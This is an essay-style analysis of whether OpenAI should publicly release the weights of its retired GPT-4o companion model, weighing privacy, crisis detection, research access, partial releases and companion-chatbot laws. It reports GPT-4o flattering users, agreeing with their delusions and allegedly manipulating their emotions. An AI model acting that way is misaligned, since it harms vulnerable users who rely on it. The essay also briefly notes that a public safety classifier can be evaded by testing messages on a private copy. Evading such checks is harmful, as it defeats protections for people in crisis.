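A person who depends on a hosted companion can lose it because of a business decision that has nothing to do with her. If she has the weights, her companion will still answer in the same way even if the company goes bankrupt or changes its plans. Access through the API, OpenAI's paid service for developers, is a weaker guarantee. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remains available through the API, but OpenAI planned to withdraw chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that many users preferred, three days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It scheduled the oldest version, from May 2024, for removal on 23 October 2026.

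However, the weights were only part of what a ChatGPT user was talking to. OpenAI's instructions to the model and the stored memories of past conversations also shaped its replies. A user who ran the weights alone might find that her companion had the right tone but no information about her.

Few people could run them on their own computers. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, but Damore cites estimates of 200 to 500 billion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a model that size would need 100 to 250 gigabytes of memory, several times what a good gaming graphics card has. Most users would therefore have to rent access from another company, which could also raise its prices or close down. Several companies could offer the same model, though, so users would no longer depend on a single one.

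The serious objection to open release is that it also preserves a model's faults. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update of April 2025 for everyone at once. If it had published the weights, some people would still be using them, especially those who most liked the flattery, since they would have had little reason to switch.

### Private conversations and unseen crises

People tell companions things they would not tell a doctor. A company can leak these conversations, train on them or, like Chai, publish them with the names removed. A court can also demand them. In 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. If the model runs on the user's own computer, no company collects the conversations unless the app sends them elsewhere.

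The same privacy means that nobody notices if a conversation becomes dangerous. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week, 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have a conversation that shows explicit signs of suicidal planning. If 10,000 people ran GPT-4o privately and resembled the average user, about 15 would have such a conversation each week. The number could well be higher, since people who go to this much trouble to keep a companion may be lonelier than average.

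But this objection holds only if hosted services notice and respond, and many do not. Australia's online safety regulator asked four companion companies how they had protected children between July and September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that three of them, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message. Yet Chai had said after the death in Belgium in 2023 that it had added a message pointing users to sources of help. Chub AI did not even try to detect self-harm, and neither it nor Nomi employed anyone to work on safety or moderation.

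A local companion with a simple built-in crisis message could therefore be safer than some hosted ones. But somebody can force a hosted service to improve, which no regulator can do with copies running on 10,000 private laptops. After receiving the regulator's questions, for example, Chai began to redirect some harmful prompts and Nomi improved its detection of self-harm.

### Inspection and correction

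Outsiders can test a hosted model by sending it messages, but only while its owner keeps it running. With the weights, they could repeat an experiment years later, examine the model's internal activity and try to find out what made it agree with a user's delusions. One contributor to OpenAI's forum also argues, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, that millions of people formed their first ideas about AI by talking to GPT-4o, and that future scholars will want to study the model itself as well as what people wrote about it.

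Researchers could not answer every question about the harm from the weights alone. For example, they would need to know which model wrote each reply, because from September 2025 ChatGPT sent some emotional or sensitive conversations to a different model even when the user had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI could also let researchers examine the model on its own computers, without publishing anything. But the company would choose the researchers and could end their access if it disliked their findings. An independent body that decided who got access would reduce this problem.

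Researchers with the weights could also publish a version of GPT-4o that no longer encouraged delusions. A careful hosting company might adopt it, but a user with delusions could keep the old copy.

### Who gets to choose

Many of the protesters objected to the way OpenAI made the decision as much as to the loss. Clubic reports that, in Lai's sample, posts that described the change as forced or imposed contained about twice as many claims about rights, consent or autonomy. Altman accepts part of this argument. In OpenAI's livestream, he said the company wanted adults to make their own choices, within limits he compared to not selling heroin. He also said that GPT-4o had made some psychologically fragile people worse, and that the company had to protect adults who were not in a state to choose what they really wanted.

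An adult's choice of AI companion mainly affects her, which is a good reason to respect it. Her choice is weaker evidence that the companion is good for her, because people rate flattering models more highly even when those models give them worse advice. A public release also lets people other than the user who asked for it decide how to use the model. A company could train the released weights to make users feel guilty for leaving, then sell the result as the return of a lost friend.

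Releasing the weights publicly also removes age checks. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from how the account is used, but anyone can run a downloaded model. Teenagers could already get past the weak checks on hosted companions, since eSafety found that none of the four services had a robust way to establish a user's age. After a public release, however, the developer would be unable to introduce a better check.

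### What GPT-4o would add to existing open models

People already run companions on open models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described users doing so before OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The day after the retirement, Damore (2026), in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, offered a guide to building a companion on a model with about 7 billion parameters, which fits on an ordinary laptop. She promised a second guide for "67B models like DeepSeek-V3", but DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so running it at home would take far more memory than that figure suggests.

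Releasing GPT-4o openly would probably add almost no risk of hacking or biological weapons, because much more capable open models are already available. The coalition that wants the March 2025 version released makes a similar argument, citing OpenAI's August 2024 safety report, which rated GPT-4o low-risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. But the report assessed an earlier version, and it rated the model's text a medium risk for persuasion, the category that matters most for a companion.

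The comparison is harder for relationships. If another open model could replace GPT-4o, its users would lose little if OpenAI withheld it. If no other model could, releasing it would benefit them greatly but would also bring back whatever made it hard to give up. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations, though a court may find some of these claims false. A person who argues that GPT-4o is irreplaceable can't also argue that releasing it would change nothing because similar models already exist.

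### Releasing some parts and keeping others

A developer can publish useful parts of a companion without publishing its weights. Foster asks OpenAI for test suites and safety documents as well as the model, and the tests and documents could help other developers even without the model. If one company reports that its companion starts agreeing with delusions after 200 messages, a competitor can check its own companion for the same fault. The company should keep some test conversations private and remove from its reports anything that might identify a user.

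A safety classifier is a separate program that reads messages and flags dangerous ones. In October 2025, OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, a non-profit that provides free safety tools. Most classifiers learn fixed categories during training, but this one reads a written policy each time and judges whether a message breaks it. In a transcript archived on SayIt, a speaker who worked on the release said that any community could use its own policy and that the model could run on a high-end phone. For example, a clinic could write a policy for detecting suicidal thoughts, and a school could write a stricter one.

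Someone who wants to evade a public classifier can test messages on a private copy until one passes. This is a serious problem for a service trying to stop users from producing illegal material. It matters less for a local check that looks for signs of crisis, because a person in distress is seldom trying to evade it.

A user may value her memories and settings more than any other part of a companion, though they may be the least useful part to anyone else. Damore collected complaints that, in the weeks around the retirement, files from ChatGPT's export tool arrived late, incomplete or not at all. In *GPT4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, another user described building an app that stored his companion's memories outside ChatGPT. With a good export, a person can give a new model her history and preferred style of conversation. This will not reproduce the old companion exactly, but a company could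 offer it to everybody without releasing any weights.

| Part | Benefit | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and incident findings | Other developers can look for the same faults | Developers may train on the tests, and reports may identify users | VERA-MH, which tests responses to suicidal users |
| Safety classifiers | Small developers and local apps get a crisis check they could not build themselves | People can practise evading the classifier in private | gpt-oss-safeguard |
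| Application code | Outsiders can check where messages go and what the app stores | Others can copy the app and remove its safeguards | SillyTavern, a free program for talking to AI characters |
| Weights | The companion can outlast its developer, and researchers can study it fully | The developer can't correct or withdraw copies | OpenAI's gpt-oss models |
| A user's memories and settings | She can take her history to another model | The file may contain other people's secrets, and a new model may continue an old delusion | ChatGPT's data export |

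OpenAI's practice fits this piecemeal approach. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that the company released gpt-oss while keeping its most valuable technology private. A developer of AI companions should normally release exports, tests and findings first, because they help people even if the weights never become public. The weights should come last because mistakes in releasing them are the hardest to undo.

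### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly regulated companions as services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Their operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

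New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Operators must also tell all users, not only minors, that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025, and the rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship, and a human to take over the conversation if a user talked explicitly about suicide. It also barred companies from designing services to create dependence or replace social contact. This ban addresses the motive behind engagement scores more directly than the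 American laws do.

Australia's industry codes have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. The regulator, eSafety, says that under the country's codes and standards, people under 18 should not be able to access pornography or material that encourages self-harm, even where adults may legally see it. Chub AI responded to the regulator's inquiry by withdrawing from Australia, which only a hosted service can do.

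Several of these duties make little sense for a program that runs offline. No employee can take over a conversation that exists only on the user's laptop. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The maker of an offline app could comply only if the app sent back at least a count of referrals, and some people choose offline apps because they don't want any data sent back.

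### Who operates a downloaded companion?

Suppose a laboratory publishes a general model. A hobbyist trains it to play an affectionate character called Marco and uploads the new weights. A small company sells an app that downloads those weights and adds a memory, and a woman runs the app at home. Any of the four could have prevented a particular harm, but the laws were not written for this arrangement.

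California defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The app company fits this definition best, because the laboratory supplied only a component and the hobbyist's file does nothing until somebody runs it with other software. New York's definition covers anyone who operates or provides a companion for a user, which might include the hobbyist if he distributed Marco as a complete program. A bare model probably isn't a companion under New York's law, because the law's definition of a companion includes remembering earlier conversations, a feature that usually comes from the app.

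The woman is hardly an operator if she is the only one who talks to Marco. But if she lets her brother use him over the home network, she arguably provides a companion to another person. Read literally, the California law might then require her to publish a suicide-prevention procedure on a website. No sensible regulator would pursue her for that, but a clear exemption for private use would be better than relying on regulators' good sense.

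Each party could reasonably have duties that match what it controls. The laboratory can test for foreseeable misuse before publishing, and the hobbyist can honestly describe how he changed the model. The app company should carry most of the responsibility to users because it chooses the default settings, writes the advertising and decides whether a crisis message appears. If the app company alone were responsible, however, a laboratory could skip safety work, publish a harmful companion model and leave others to package it.

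European law divides responsibility in a similar way. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and allows claims for medically recognised damage to psychological health. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that puts such software into its own commercial product can be liable for defects in it. The hobbyist would therefore probably be exempt, while the app company would not. It is less clear whether a large company that gave away a retired model would be exempt, because it might do so partly to promote its business.

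Australia also places duties on websites that distribute models, under a separate standard on illegal material such as child abuse images. A regulator could extend these duties to companions, for example by requiring a site to remove models advertised as sexual partners for children. This would make new copies harder to find but would not affect existing ones.

### A retired model that people grew attached to

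Releasing GPT-4o openly would give hackers little new capability and would greatly benefit some former users, although nobody knows how many of them it would harm. Because the model is so large, most would use it through companies other than OpenAI. Those companies would be operators under the Californian law, so many users would still have some legal protection, though less if the company was abroad or ignored the rules.

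The #keep4o movement asks for text-only weights, which would leave out the model's ability to speak and make pictures. That limit is sensible, but text-only weights may not exist. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network for text, images and sound, so engineers would have to remove the image and sound parts and then test what was left. The company would also need to test versions deliberately made manipulative, as it tested dangerous versions of gpt-oss.

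OpenAI should at least promise to keep the weights. Deleting them is as irreversible as publishing them, and storage costs almost nothing. Even 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. According to ITHome, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released publicly. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. OpenAI could make the same promise, repair its export tool and let an independent body grant researchers access while it considers a wider release.

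People can accept all of this and still disagree about publishing the model. Someone who cares most about adults' freedom to choose may think that unproven lawsuits are too weak a reason to keep a helpful model from thousands of people. Another may answer that OpenAI's own chief executive has said the model harmed some users, and that their families suffer harm they never chose. Delay would also hurt Damore's supporters, who want their companion now. If OpenAI takes five years to decide, most of them will have lost it even if the company then releases it.

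### A small local companion for adults

The case for release is much stronger for a modest companion built on an existing open model. With 8 billion parameters stored at four bits each, the model takes up about 4 gigabytes, so it runs on an ordinary laptop and gives its owner privacy that few users would get from a release of GPT-4o's weights. Anyone can already download the original model, so the release adds only the new training and the app.

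The new training could make an ordinary model possessive or flattering, so before release the developer should test the model in conversations at least as long as those users will have, and publish the results. The app should keep old versions available when it updates, so that nobody loses a familiar companion overnight, but it should warn users clearly if one has a dangerous fault.

An openly released companion should also include a crisis check that works offline. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from a person at risk, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of harmless messages. In 10,000 messages, it will correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 100, so about 8 per cent of its alerts will be real. If the app called an ambulance or a relative for every alert, people would find it unbearable and switch the check off. A short message offering a helpline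 does little harm if the alert is false.

Because the user can still remove the check, some people would insist on a hosted service, where a trained person could follow up on the most serious alerts. Others would reply that many users would not mention suicide if they thought a stranger might read the conversation. An experiment could measure how often people disclose suicidal thoughts to local and hosted companions, but it would not settle whether an adult has a right to a private conversation that might harm her.

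People also disagree about how much benefit a developer should have to show. The trials by Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit after a month, and a regulator who treated companions like medicines would want better evidence before approving one. However, we do not normally require evidence of benefit for novels or computer games, and a small companion that makes no medical claims is more like these than like a medicine.

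### A companion for children

A child cannot give the kind of consent that supports releasing companions openly to adults, and she may not understand that an affectionate program has no feelings for her. Her parents can choose for her, but they will not read 150 messages a night. A developer who makes a companion for children should therefore keep it on a service that an accountable company can correct or switch off.

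This control proved useful in November 2025, when testers from US PIRG, an American consumer group, found that Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o, would discuss sexual fetishes and explain where to find knives. OpenAI cut off the manufacturer's access. If the bear had contained its own copy of an open model, the manufacturer could still have recalled it, but the model's developer could not have shut it off.

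Publishing the weights would also be dangerous, because a model trained to win a child's trust could help an adult who wanted to abuse that trust, and safeguards added in training would be easy to remove. The developer should still publish its safety tests, incident findings and the code that shows where a child's messages go. Independent testers should be able to pose as children on the live service, as Common Sense Media's testers did.

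Hosted companions may still be unsafe for children. In a 2026 eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 8 per cent had used a companion app. But of those who had used any AI companion or assistant, 54 per cent had used one for purposes such as personal advice or talking about their feelings. Rules that apply only to products sold as companions would miss much of this use. Age checks on the device might help, because they could work for local programs too. A California law signed in 2025, AB 1043, requires operating systems to pass a user's age range to apps from 2027, though it relies on the age somebody enters when setting up the device.

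Common Sense Media would keep AI companions away from everyone under 18. Some parents would disagree, such as those whose autistic son finds it easier to talk to his classmates after practising conversations with a companion. They might also prefer to run a model on the family computer than let a company record everything he says. A small assistant with no invented personality, used under their supervision, could meet that need without a public release of weights trained to befriend children.
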